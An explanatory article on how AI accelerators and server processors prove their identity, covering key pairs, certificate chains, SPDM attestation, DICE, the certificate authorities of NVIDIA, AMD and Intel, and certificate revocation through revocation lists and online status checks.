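# Certificate authorities, revocation and key lifecycle for AI accelerator identities

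## What a cryptographic chip identity is

A cryptographic chip identity consists of a secret key inside a chip and a signed public record that ties the key to a genuine part from a particular manufacturer. Data-centre AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, carry such identities, as do many server processors, network cards and phones. A remote computer can test whether a chip holds the secret key without learning the key. Companies that rent computing power can run this test before they send confidential data to a machine in someone else's building. Governments are interested in chip identities as a possible way to track chips whose export they restrict.

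### Labels and secret keys

The older way to identify hardware is a printed name and serial number, which anyone who can reach the hardware can change. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025), workers in several American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels on graphics processors (GPUs, the most common AI accelerators) with labels reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a fake company. The shipping papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. The complaint concerns brand labels and does not mention serial numbers.

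Serial numbers do feature in a larger case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, as part of an alleged scheme to send such servers on to China. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas to satisfy auditors. Before a U.S. Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the replicas and their boxes. The relabelling in both cases is an allegation by prosecutors.

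A replica with the right sticker can pass a visual inspection, but not a test that requires the secret key inside the real chip. The inspector has to switch the machine on to run this test. The key also stays in the chip when the label is removed or replaced, so a GPU marked "SANDKYAN" still holds the key that Nvidia gave it.

Governments now care about chip identity because of cases like these. The United States requires a licence to export advanced accelerators to China, and buyers have looked for ways round the rule. In another case from March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice accused three people of naming Thai companies as the purchasers of servers meant for China. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make exported chips verify their location, and NVIDIA has built a location tool. The recipient of a location report needs to be able to tell which chip it concerns, because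 otherwise a computer in a permitted country could send reports on behalf of a chip somewhere else.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

The secret belongs to a key pair, which consists of two mathematically related numbers, one private and one public. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's 2023 specification, the signer uses the private key to generate a digital signature on a message. The party or service checking the signature, called the verifier, uses the public key. In the elliptic-curve version, the private key is a large random whole number *d*, and the public key is a point on a curve, *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a publicly known fixed starting point. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but there is no practical way to compute *d* from *Q* on an ordinary computer. To sign, the chip combines *d* with a one-time random number and a hash of the message (a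 short digest that changes if the message changes at all). The verifier puts the signature, the hash and *Q* into an equation, which fails if someone has altered the message or signed it with a different key.

This shows that whoever holds *d* signed the message, but *Q* alone doesn't identify the holder, because a forger can make a key pair as easily as a chip maker can. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a public key belongs to a named device or organisation. The usual format is X.509, which is also used for secure websites. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets the rules for using it on the internet.

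The verifier must then have some reason to trust the CA's key, which a second certificate can supply. Device makers commonly use a root CA to certify one or more intermediate CAs, often one per product or factory, and these certify the chips. The sequence of certificates from the device's key up to the root is the certificate chain. The root CA signs the root certificate with its own key. Since anyone can produce a self-signed certificate, the verifier has to obtain the right one in advance from a source it trusts. NVIDIA's verification software, for example, receives a root certificate from the GPU's driver along with the rest of the chain, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software replaces this certificate with a local copy. A compromised driver therefore cannot pass off a forged chain as genuine.

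Instead of using certificate chains, a maker could give every verifier a list of individual public keys. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference description from the Internet Engineering Task Force, discusses both arrangements. A list limits trust to particular devices, which suits an owner who distrusts hardware that other people have handled. A maker's signature extends trust to every device the maker vouches for, and it scales better because a verifier with one root certificate can check millions of chips it has no record of.

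### One challenge and response

Devices need a common protocol for this exchange, and data-centre hardware uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers, developed the specification, and ISO/IEC made it an international standard in *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). A typical check runs as follows.

1. The verifier and the chip settle on a version of the protocol and a set of cryptographic algorithms.
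2. The verifier requests the certificate chain, and the chip returns it.
3. The verifier generates a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has practically no chance of ever using twice, and sends it as a challenge.
4. The chip signs the challenge with the private key that matches the last certificate in the chain.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key in that last certificate. It then checks each certificate with the public key of the one above, until it reaches the root certificate that it already holds.

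The nonce stops an attacker from capturing one valid answer from a real chip and reusing it for years. Nobody could have predicted the number, so a signature over it must be newer than the challenge. A signed timestamp could serve the same purpose, but the chip would then need a clock that the verifier trusts, and Birkholz and colleagues observe that many protected environments have none. They also note that a nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the signed information may be older. For example, a chip may have recorded the state of its firmware at start-up, weeks before the challenge.

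The exchange also does not establish where the chip is. A decoy with a network connection could forward the challenge to a real chip in another country and return that chip's answer, which would carry a valid, fresh signature. An inspector who wants to know what is in a particular machine therefore has to rule out forwarding, for instance by disconnecting the machine from outside networks before testing it.

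Supporting SPDM also doesn't guarantee that a device can do all this. DMTF requires the opening negotiation, but lists signing answers to challenges and delivering firmware measurements as optional.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

A chip's behaviour depends on its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. An identity that covered only the silicon would stay the same if an attacker replaced the firmware. Many designs therefore derive further keys from both a secret fixed in the hardware and a measurement of the firmware, normally a hash of its code.

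The best-known scheme is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a small piece of hardware or start-up code that runs before any other firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines its output, the compound device identifier (CDI), with a formula that a manufacturer may implement as

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC)).

UDS is the unique device secret, and FMC is the "first measured code", the first program to run after DICE. H is a hash function. HMAC is a keyed hash, which mixes a secret with a message so that nobody can recover the secret from the result. On Android phones, the start-up code typically reads the UDS from fuses that the factory programmed with a random value, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*.

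After a reset, DICE measures the first program, computes the CDI, blocks all further access to the device secret, erases any traces of it from memory, and only then lets the program run. If malware replaces the program, the hash changes, so DICE computes a different CDI. The malware cannot compute the old value, because DICE blocks access to the device secret before the malware runs. A legitimate security patch also changes the CDI.

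A CDI is a secret value and cannot by itself sign anything that outsiders can check. *Open Profile for DICE*, from Pigweed, a Google-led open-source project for embedded software, specifies how to add signing keys and certificates. DICE derives one key pair from the device secret and another from the CDI. It uses the private key from the device secret to sign a certificate for the CDI's public key, then destroys that private key and derives it again at the next start. An outside authority certifies the public key from the device secret once, during manufacturing. Each program can repeat the procedure for the next program it loads, using its own CDI in place of the device secret, which adds one certificate to the chain per layer.

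The first key pair in the resulting chain is the device identity key, which comes straight from the hardware. It is unique to one chip, and DMTF specifies that it stays constant whatever firmware the device runs. The keys below it can change with every firmware update, and the chip issues their certificates. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator follows a similar pattern. Gu and colleagues report that the GPU derives an attestation key from a secret stored in its fuses and from firmware measurements, and that the device identity key signs that key's certificate.

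DICE cannot measure itself. The Trusted Computing Group allows manufacturers to update DICE through a secure process, but an update normally leaves the CDI unchanged, so a malicious update would not be detectable from the derived keys. DICE is therefore part of the root of trust, the hardware and start-up code that everything else relies on to work correctly.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

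An attestation is a chip's signed report of its identity, firmware and configuration. A verifier evaluates the report and passes its conclusion to a relying party, which acts on it, for example by releasing data or refusing service. The conclusions the relying party may draw depend on which parts of the attestation the verifier checked.

A valid chain to the maker's root, together with a fresh signature, supports the conclusion that the part is genuine if the private key has never left the chip and the maker's CA has signed only keys that belong to real parts. Both conditions depend on the factory. Birkholz and colleagues note that if equipment outside the chip generates the key, the maker must keep it confidential all the way into the silicon. If the chip generates its own key, the maker still has to prevent an attacker from adding another public key to those waiting to be signed.

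The chain can also show that the part is one particular chip, but only if no two chips share a key. DMTF strongly recommends unique keys but does not require them. If a manufacturer put the same key in a whole batch, every chip in it would pass as genuine, but a verifier could not tell them apart. Some systems, such as direct anonymous attestation, deliberately let a device prove that it belongs to a large set of valid devices without revealing which one it is. Even a unique key identifies a chip only as the holder of that key. The chip can be linked to an invoice, a buyer or a printed serial number only if someone recorded which key went with each.

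A valid certificate chain does not show that the chip runs approved firmware, because the device identity certificate remains valid even if the firmware is outdated or malicious. Certificates lower in the chain may contain firmware measurements, but a valid signature on a measurement shows only who reported it. The verifier has to compare the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that acceptable firmware produces. An H100's report holds 64 measurement records, and Gu and colleagues describe how NVIDIA's software compares them with values that the company publishes. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar arrangement for its network chips, in which the company both vouches for the devices and supplies the reference values. In these cases, "approved"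 means approved by the manufacturer. Firmware that matches may still have flaws, and a relying party may reject a version that the manufacturer still lists.

Neither the chain nor the measurements show that the chip's holder is authorised to have it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. The company may want to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, but it cannot use the manufacturer's signature to distinguish them from other healthy laptops from the same manufacturer. A verifier has the same problem with a diverted chip, which is a genuine part that has reached a place or user not allowed under its export terms. The chip has the same key and certificates as when it left the factory, and it can run the same approved firmware. To recognise it as diverted, the verifier needs information from outside the chip, such as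 a current record of who may hold it and where. SPDM does not supply that record. DMTF designed the protocol to deliver evidence to whoever enforces a policy, and left the policy to others.

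## Who signs the certificates in current GPUs and server processors

NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each run the certificate authorities for their own chips. They differ mainly in when they sign. NVIDIA signs a GPU's identity certificate once, during manufacture, and the GPU then certifies another key that depends on its firmware. AMD and Intel issue a separate certificate for each security version of a processor's firmware, through online services that customers contact after the processor has left the factory.

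### The five certificates of an H100

Gu and colleagues obtained an H100's certificate chain by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and verification software. The chain has five certificates, listed here from the chip upwards.

1. The attestation certificate contains the public key that verifies the GPU's reports. The GPU signs this certificate with its device identity key.
2. The device identity certificate contains the public half of the device identity key. A CA that NVIDIA calls the provisioner signs it.
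3. The provisioner certificate belongs to the CA that signs individual GPUs.
4. The model certificate sits between the provisioner and the root. Its name suggests that it covers one model of GPU.
5. The root certificate belongs to NVIDIA's root CA.

The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, which are specific to that chip. The driver supplies the other three, which many GPUs can share, so there is little reason to store them in each chip.

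The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy. If an attacker builds a chain under a false root, verification fails at the model certificate, because its signature does not match NVIDIA's real root key. The verifier can safely accept the model and provisioner certificates from the driver, since an attacker who alters them cannot produce the signatures that link them to the real root.

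The verifier checks the certificate chain from the device identity certificate up to the root and queries NVIDIA to find out whether any of the certificates have been revoked. It requests the GPU's report only if the chain passes.

NVIDIA burns the device identity key into fuses during silicon manufacture. Gu and colleagues report that only SEC2, a security processor on the GPU, can access this key. Since the key signs the attestation certificate, the GPU acts as a CA for its own attestation key. After a firmware update, the GPU can derive a new attestation key and certify it without a new signature from NVIDIA.

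A separate certificate chain covers the reference values for the GPU's firmware. The verifier completes that chain with its own copy of a different root certificate. NVIDIA also signs reference values for its network chips under a dedicated root, with product-specific CAs below it. Someone who stole a key for signing reference values could approve malicious firmware but could not forge a GPU's identity. The separation gives less protection against someone who can forge a GPU's identity, because NVIDIA publishes the reference values and the forger can copy them into a false report.

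### Signing in the factory

Gu and colleagues do not say where NVIDIA runs the provisioner CA. NVIDIA does describe what happens at the factory for another part, the trusted platform module (TPM) on the switch trays of its Blackwell racks. A TPM is a standard security chip that stores keys and records which software a computer started. A switch tray connects a rack's GPUs to one another.

According to NVIDIA (2026), the TPM's certificate chain starts from a common root CA, which a central service stores and manages. The root certifies an intermediate CA for TPM identities, which NVIDIA keeps at its headquarters. Below it are several provisioning-facility intermediates for each manufacturing facility. These sign the certificates for individual TPMs, and NVIDIA ships the tray with the TPM's certificate already in place.

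The H100 chain also has three levels of CA. The model certificate corresponds to the headquarters intermediate, and the provisioner certificate to the facility intermediate. NVIDIA probably signs GPUs in much the same way, but its description covers only the TPM.

NVIDIA does not explain why it delegates signing to factories, but a likely reason is that a new chip has no trusted key with which to prove its identity. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, describes how a provisioner gives a device its first identity. The device sends a public key, and the provisioner's CA signs a certificate for that key. The CA does not challenge the device first, because the device has no earlier trusted key with which to respond. The specification therefore requires a trusted facility and a secure channel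 between the provisioner and the device. The assurance that the key belongs to a real chip comes from physical control of the production line, which a CA at a distant headquarters would lack.

The TPM is a partial exception because it arrives with an identity from another company. Its manufacturer certifies an endorsement key, which can decrypt messages but cannot sign them. In the usual TPM procedure, a CA encrypts a random value so that the chip can recover it only if it holds both the endorsement key and the attestation key to be certified. Returning the correct value shows that both keys are in the same TPM. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the endorsement key's purpose is to prove ownership of the TPM. A newly made GPU has no such key from an earlier supplier.

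Delegation also keeps the root key out of daily use, because the root has to sign only a few intermediates, while the factory CAs sign a certificate for every chip. If one facility's key leaks, NVIDIA can withdraw trust from that intermediate without replacing the root in every verifier, although genuine chips certified under it would also lose trust. Running several intermediates for each factory reduces the number of chips that depend on any one.

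### Where the secret comes from

The factory must also decide whether the chip generates its own secret or receives one from outside. The Open Compute Project recommends that the chip generate the unique device secret and the identity key pair, so that neither secret leaves the chip. It acknowledges that provisioners often prefer to generate these values elsewhere and inject them. Outside equipment works faster and can test the randomness of many keys together, which may reveal a pattern left by a weak random number generator even when each key looks sound on its own.

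With injection, a provisioner that already knows a chip's secret can compute the matching public key and prepare the certificate in advance, without waiting for the chip to send anything. According to the specification, this removes the need for a CA on the manufacturing line. However, someone at the provisioner's site could copy the secret, and anyone with a copy could impersonate the chip from any computer.

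The specification requires a provisioner to report whether the chip or outside equipment generated the key. The account of the H100 does not show which method NVIDIA used, since NVIDIA could fuse the key into the chip in either case.

The Open Compute Project advises designers to assume the manufacturing environment is hostile and its networks are fully compromised. It places the CA's private key in a hardware security module, a protected device that signs on request without releasing the key. It also calls for auditing how many certificates the CA signs and how many parts the factory produces and scraps. If a factory made 10,000 working chips and its CA signed 10,050 certificates, someone would have to account for the extra 50 certificates.

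An audit that compares the number of certificates with the number of chips would not detect an insider who replaced one chip's public key with another key just before the CA signed it. The numbers would still match, and the fraud would come to light only if someone tested the chip against its certificate. If an attacker copied the CA's key, the factory's count would not include signatures made elsewhere.

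### What each key could falsify

The damage an attacker can do depends on the level of the stolen key. An attacker with the attestation key of one H100 can sign false reports in that GPU's name. The key depends on the firmware, so the GPU stops using it after an update that changes the measured code. A verifier that required the new firmware could then reject reports signed with the old key.

The device identity key gives the attacker more freedom because it can certify a new attestation key for any firmware the attacker claims to run, and it stays the same through updates. An attacker with a copy could run malicious software on an ordinary computer and present it as an H100 with approved firmware. But the false reports would all carry the identity of one real GPU, so a verifier could reject them by rejecting that GPU.

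Whoever controls a facility intermediate's private key can generate any number of key pairs and certify each one as a separate chip, even though no such chip exists. No cryptographic test would distinguish these certificates from those of real chips. To detect them, a verifier would need a list of the chips the factory actually made. If the intermediate belongs to one product line, as the H100's model certificate suggests, the false chips have to belong to that line.

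An attacker with the private key of the headquarters or model CA can issue an intermediate certificate for a factory that doesn't exist and use it to certify any number of fake chips. With the root key, the attacker can do this for every product under that root. NVIDIA, or anyone able to compel it, has the technical ability to do the same with either key.

### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Intel (2026) provides sample results from NVIDIA's verification service for Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper. The results give a single status for each GPU's certificate chain and do not name the certificates in it. They include a check that a firmware identifier in the chain matches the attestation report, which suggests that Blackwell GPUs, like the H100, have a certificate near the bottom of the chain that depends on firmware. The sample also gives separate results for the certificate chains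 behind the reference values for the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware.

Public documentation is more detailed for the switch trays in Blackwell racks. NVIDIA lists external roots of trust for the management controller, a programmable logic chip, the processor's boot firmware and the switch chips. Each root of trust is a separate security component that measures the firmware of the part it protects. NVIDIA's example output shows five on one tray, because the tray has two switch chips. With the TPM, the tray has six attesting components, and each has a certificate chain that ends at an NVIDIA CA. NVIDIA (2026) does not support certificates from other issuers for the external roots of trust.

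The TPM's signed reports describe the boot software of the tray's own operating system and part of the processor's start-up configuration. The five external roots of trust report the firmware images of the components they protect. The management controller can gather these five reports for an outside verifier, but the verifier has to request the TPM's report over another network connection.

For Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA publishes certificates through NVIDIA Device Identity Services, its public site for device certificates. The list there includes a root called "NVIDIA Platform Identity CA", an intermediate for switch-tray identities, and four lower intermediates numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. These four occupy the same position as the facility CAs in the Blackwell tray's TPM chain. They may also belong to particular factories, but nothing in the list confirms this or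 explains the gaps in the numbering.

The list contains no certificates for Rubin GPUs, and NVIDIA does not appear to have published their certificate chain elsewhere. NVIDIA has described the chain for the ConnectX-9, the network chip in Vera Rubin racks. It includes the top three certificates in the chip's software image and writes the fourth into protected memory during manufacture. The chip generates the rest when it starts.

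NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of six certificates on the BlueField-3, an older network processor. The first four have the same origins as on the ConnectX-9. The chip creates the fifth and sixth at each start and keeps them in temporary memory. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the main firmware. The chip signs its measurements with the private key for the sixth.

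### AMD's versioned keys

AMD's server processors can protect virtual machines with SEV-SNP, which encrypts a machine's memory and issues signed reports about it. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes the certificates used to verify those reports. The AMD Root Key (ARK) certifies the AMD SEV Key (ASK), the ASK certifies the processor's VCEK, and the VCEK signs the reports.

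AMD has a separate root for most processor generations, so a leak of one generation's root would not expose the others. The exception in the specification is Siena, which uses the keys of the related Genoa design. The specification covers only EPYC server processors, not AMD's Instinct accelerators.

A processor derives its VCEK from a unique device secret and the security patch levels of components including the bootloader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. An update that raises any of these levels changes the VCEK, so the processor needs a new certificate. The certificate lists the patch levels, so a verifier can see which ones AMD has vouched for. An attacker who extracts the VCEK for an old version but not the device secret does not get the key for the next version.

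Every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero and the subject name "SEV-VCEK", so only an extension identifies the individual chip. The extension contains a hardware identifier, which is 64 bytes long on older generations and 8 bytes from the Turin generation on. It also contains the exact silicon revision, such as "Milan-B0".

AMD creates each certificate when a customer requests it. The request consists of the hardware identifier and the patch levels, and the processor takes no part in the exchange. AMD must therefore be able to work out the public key for any processor at any permitted set of patch levels. On Milan processors, three of the levels can take 128 values each and the fourth can take 256, giving about 537 million combinations per chip. AMD could hardly have recorded a key for each combination in the factory, so it probably keeps secret material for every processor and derives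 the keys from that. If so, someone who obtained this material could sign reports as any of those processors without stealing anything from the chips.

This design requires contacting AMD whenever patch levels change. To avoid delays, AMD lets customers request certificates for unreleased levels and store them before the update arrives.

Cloud providers have an alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). The IETF draft standard *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) describes it as a key derived from a secret that AMD shares with the provider. Under AMD's *versioned loaded endorsement key certificate definition*, the VLEK certificate identifies the provider by the name in the certificate that the provider uses to connect to AMD's service. A relying party that wants to recognise a particular processor should ask for evidence signed with the VCEK, because the VLEK is derived from the provider's secret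 rather than the chip's.

### Intel's provisioning service

Intel built its certificate chain for SGX, which protects selected parts of a program, and also uses it for TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. The chain has two intermediate CAs under one root (Intel, 2020). The Processor CA issues certificates for Provisioning Certification Keys (PCKs) on computers with a single processor package, and the Platform CA issues them for computers with several.

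A PCK belongs to one processor or one multi-processor server at one security version. Its certificate contains a platform identifier that stays the same across security versions, the version numbers of sixteen components, and a code for the type of processor. A protected Intel program uses the PCK to certify separate attestation keys on the same machine, so the PCK does not have to sign the customer's reports itself. The H100's device identity key also certifies an attestation key, but unlike the PCK, it does not change with the security version.

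Intel's Processor CA and Platform CA certificates also contain a field that bars these intermediates from certifying further CAs. Someone who stole one of their keys could sign certificates for fake processors, but a verifier that follows the rules would reject any chain with another CA below the intermediate.

For a single-processor computer, the customer sends the encrypted platform identifier and the version numbers to Intel's online service, which returns a certificate without requiring earlier registration. A server with several processors needs another step, because the processors attest as one platform, whose identity depends on shared root keys they establish after the machine is assembled. The server puts these keys into a file called a platform manifest. Intel checks that the manifest came from genuine processors that it has not revoked, then uses the root keys to derive the public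 half of the PCK.

Owners of these servers can choose whether Intel keeps the root keys. If the owner registers the server directly, Intel stores the keys and can reuse them after an update. If the owner sends the manifest only as part of a certificate request, Intel derives the PCK and immediately discards the root keys, so the owner must supply a manifest again for later certificates. A flag in the PCK certificate shows which policy applies. Discarding the root keys means a later breach at Intel would expose fewer keys, but the owner must still trust Intel to delete them.

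| Certificate | Signer | When | What it identifies | Changes with firmware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner CA | During manufacture | One GPU | No |
| H100 attestation | The GPU's device identity key | After the GPU derives the attestation key | The GPU's attestation key for its current firmware | Yes |
| Blackwell switch-tray TPM | An NVIDIA facility intermediate | Before delivery | One TPM's attestation key | No; the TPM reports firmware separately |
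| BlueField-3, fifth and sixth levels | The chip | At each start | Keys tied to particular firmware hashes | Yes |
| AMD VCEK | AMD's ASK for that product | On request | One processor and its patch levels | Yes, when a patch level changes |
| Intel PCK | Intel's Processor CA or Platform CA | On request | One processor or multi-processor server, and its security version | Yes, when the security version changes |

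### Linking the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

Confidential computing aims to protect a customer's data from the company that operates the machine, even while the machine is processing it. On a GPU server, this takes two certificate chains, one for the CPU and one for the GPU. Gu and colleagues' test server had AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, so a full check would end at an AMD root and an NVIDIA root.

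The CPU chain is necessary because the data passes through the CPU first. A protected virtual machine holds the customer's code and data, runs NVIDIA's driver, and agrees on encryption keys with the GPU. On an H100, the driver and the GPU establish one shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. If the virtual machine is an ordinary one, the operator can read the data or the keys there before anything reaches the GPU, and the GPU's attestation would still pass every test. Gu and colleagues treat the virtual machine as part of what the GPU's security depends on, and they cite many flaws that researchers have found in AMD's and Intel's protections.

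The CPU's report can show that a genuine processor is protecting the virtual machine, but not what is at the other end of the connection. The virtual machine might be sending decrypted data to an imitation GPU, or to a real one with altered firmware. The GPU chain addresses this risk.

Unless something ties them together, valid results from both chains show only that a genuine CPU and a genuine GPU exist, possibly in different buildings. In a relay attack, the operator connects a decoy to the protected virtual machine, and the decoy forwards the challenge to a real H100 elsewhere. If the virtual machine then agrees on encryption keys with the decoy in a separate step, the decoy can read everything the customer sends.

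The defence is to make the GPU that signs the report also prove that it holds the encryption keys. A device in the middle can then forward messages but cannot decrypt them. To let the customer confirm that the virtual machine performed this check, the CPU's report can include a measurement of the virtual machine's software, which the customer can compare with the measurement of the version that refuses to use an unverified GPU. The virtual machine can also place a hash of the GPU's evidence in the CPU's signed report, so that nobody can later pair that report with evidence from another GPU.

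Using the same nonce for both reports shows only that the CPU and GPU answered the same request. It doesn't show that they are in the same machine, because an operator could forward one request to machines in two places.

In a substitution attack, the operator changes the hardware after attestation. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can detach GPUs and move them between virtual machines. A replacement GPU would not have the original's encryption keys, so it could not read traffic meant for the original. The virtual machine would have to establish new keys with the replacement, and it should repeat the attestation first.

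Intel offers a combined check of the virtual machine and the GPU, which it recommends over attesting the GPU alone. Its software collects CPU evidence from the virtual machine and GPU evidence from the GPU driver. Intel's service verifies the CPU evidence and sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, then includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service does not respond, Intel returns no result. A customer can use a local verifier for the GPU evidence instead, but that verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Combining the results makes them easier to check, but protection against relay attacks still depends on how the virtual machine and the GPU established their keys.

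The problem grows with the size of the system. An NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs, and network and switch chips, and the company says its confidential computing covers the whole rack. A verifier has to establish that all these parts are genuine and belong to the same rack. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, say one challenge they have met is binding separate components together to protect against relay and substitution attacks. They also report inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

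## What revocation does, and how a verifier learns of it

Revocation is an issuer's published statement that verifiers should stop trusting a certificate before its end date. The issuer cannot take the certificate back, because copies remain in the chip and on other people's servers, and the signature on each copy is still valid. A verifier therefore has to learn of the revocation separately, from a signed list or an online service. Cooper and colleagues give the usual reasons for revoking: the holder changes its name, its relationship with the CA changes, or someone has copied, or may have copied, the private key.

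A GPU whose certificate has been revoked keeps its fused key, trains models as fast as before and can still sign attestation reports. The revocation has an effect only when a verifier checks the certificate's status and a relying party then withholds data or service. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a user whose GPU fails the revocation check stop using it and obtain a replacement, but an owner who never attests the GPU can ignore this advice.

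Revocation applies to a certificate, not to the key inside it. If a data-centre operator has issued its own certificate for a chip's key, NVIDIA's revocation of its certificate does not cancel the operator's. Verifiers that trust only the operator's root would still accept the chip.

### Expiry, deactivation, old firmware and disabled chips

A certificate expires when the end date written in it passes. Nobody has to publish anything, and a verifier needs only a correct clock to notice. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results that the company's verification software returns, has separate values for expired and revoked certificates. In Intel's sample results for Blackwell GPUs, the device certificate chain is valid until the end of 9999. With an end date that distant, expiry won't take a stolen key out of use, so NVIDIA has to revoke the certificate. Some issuers in other fields use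 short-lived certificates and decline to renew them instead of revoking them.

Deactivation happens when an input to a key's derivation changes, so the device derives a different key pair. The Open Compute Project defines the term in a draft specification on device identity and gives the example of a tenant who leases a device and certifies a key that depends on the owner's configuration and the first changeable firmware. If the owner updates that firmware, the device derives a new key and can no longer sign under the tenant's certificate. If the owner restores the old firmware, the old key returns and the certificate works again. The tenant publishes nothing during these changes, so a status server would never report a revocation. To rule out the old firmware permanently, the tenant must also revoke the certificate. Otherwise, an attacker who can reinstall a vulnerable version can make the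 certificate work again.

Verifiers can also reject a chip because its firmware is out of date. The chip's identity remains valid, and an update solves the problem. NVIDIA signs reference values for each version of its driver and start-up firmware, and it can cause such a rejection by revoking the certificate behind those values. It then instructs users to switch to a version it has not revoked. A "revoked" result can therefore call for a software update or a new GPU, depending on which certificate chain it concerns.

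An issuer can revoke the certificate of a chip that it cannot find or contact, but the chip will keep running. Physically disabling the chip, for example by blowing a fuse that its start-up code checks, would stop it from working. Unlike revocation, this requires a suitable mechanism in the silicon and some way to trigger it.

### Certificate revocation lists

The older way to announce revocations is the certificate revocation list (CRL). It works as follows.

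1. The CA receives a report, for instance that someone has copied a chip's key, and accepts it as genuine.
2. The CA adds the certificate's serial number and the revocation date to its list. It can also give a reason.
3. The CA, or another body that it has authorised, signs and dates the new list and puts it on a public server.
4. The verifier downloads the list, checks the signature and date, and looks for the serial number of the certificate in question.

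The verifier does not have to trust the server, because nobody can alter the list without invalidating its signature. Each CA normally publishes its own list, so a full check of an H100 would need the lists from the provisioner, the model CA and the root.

A CA issues its lists at regular intervals, such as every hour, day or week. Cooper and colleagues point out that a revocation may not reach verifiers until the next list is due. They also define an "invalidity date", the date when the key was known or suspected to have leaked, which can be earlier than the revocation date. This date helps a relying party that has stored attestation reports. If a thief copied a key in May and the CA revoked the certificate in July, a report signed in June is suspect.

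Because AMD's VCEK certificates all have the serial number zero, a standard CRL could not single out one processor. An entry for zero would cover every VCEK certificate from the same CA.

NVIDIA provides for CRLs on at least some products. An IETF wiki page reproduces a certificate that NVIDIA uses to sign reference values for its ConnectX-7 network chip. The certificate contains the addresses of a CRL and an online status service.

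### Illustration: a list of 100,000 revoked chips

Suppose a CA has revoked 100,000 chip certificates, each with a 16-byte serial number. With the standard encoding, each entry in the revocation list takes about 35 bytes, with 18 for the serial number, 15 for the revocation date and 2 for the wrapper around them. A reason code adds 14 bytes per entry. The list is then about 3.5 megabytes without reason codes and 4.9 megabytes with them.

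A data centre can download the longer list in under a second, but a small security controller might have too little memory to store it. A verifier that fetched the list every day would download about 1.8 gigabytes a year, nearly all of it repeated. To avoid this, a CA can publish a delta CRL, which contains only the changes since an earlier complete list. A delta with 100 new entries would take about 5 kilobytes.

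Revocation lists for chips may also never shrink. Under the rules that Cooper and colleagues set out, a CA may remove an entry only after the revoked certificate has expired, so the entry for a certificate that lasts until 9999 is effectively permanent.

### Asking about one certificate

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a verifier check the status of a single certificate instead of downloading a list. *RFC 6960* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines the current version. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number with hashes of the issuer's name and public key, and it may add a nonce. The server, known as a responder, returns a signed response containing the certificate's status, the latest time at which that status was known to be correct, and usually the time by which newer information will be available.

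Before relying on a response about a certificate's status, the verifier checks that the response concerns the right certificate, that its signature is valid, and that the signer is authorized to answer for the certificate's issuer. It also checks that the status was confirmed recently enough and that the time given for the next update has not passed.

An OCSP response takes about a kilobyte, while the list in the illustration takes 4.9 megabytes. OCSP therefore uses less data than the list unless a verifier checks more than about 5,000 chips a day.

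The status can be "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Good" means that the issuer has not revoked any current certificate with that serial number. As Santesson and colleagues explain, it does not necessarily mean that the issuer ever created such a certificate. If someone steals a factory CA's key and signs certificates for chips that don't exist, a responder may therefore report them as "good". A responder with a complete record of issued certificates may instead answer "revoked" for a serial number that the CA never used, but the standard makes this optional. A forger could also get round this check by copying the serial number of a real GPU, because the request does not include the chip's public key and the responder could not tell the forged certificate from the real one.

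"Unknown" usually means that the responder does not serve the issuer in question. The verifier can then try another source, such as a CRL.

### NVIDIA's status service

NVIDIA opened its OCSP service for general use in July 2023. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service initially covered the H100's device certificates and the certificates used to verify the reference values for the H100's driver and start-up firmware. In August 2024 NVIDIA added the same two kinds of certificate for NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs. Intel's sample results include a "good" status for Blackwell GPUs as well.

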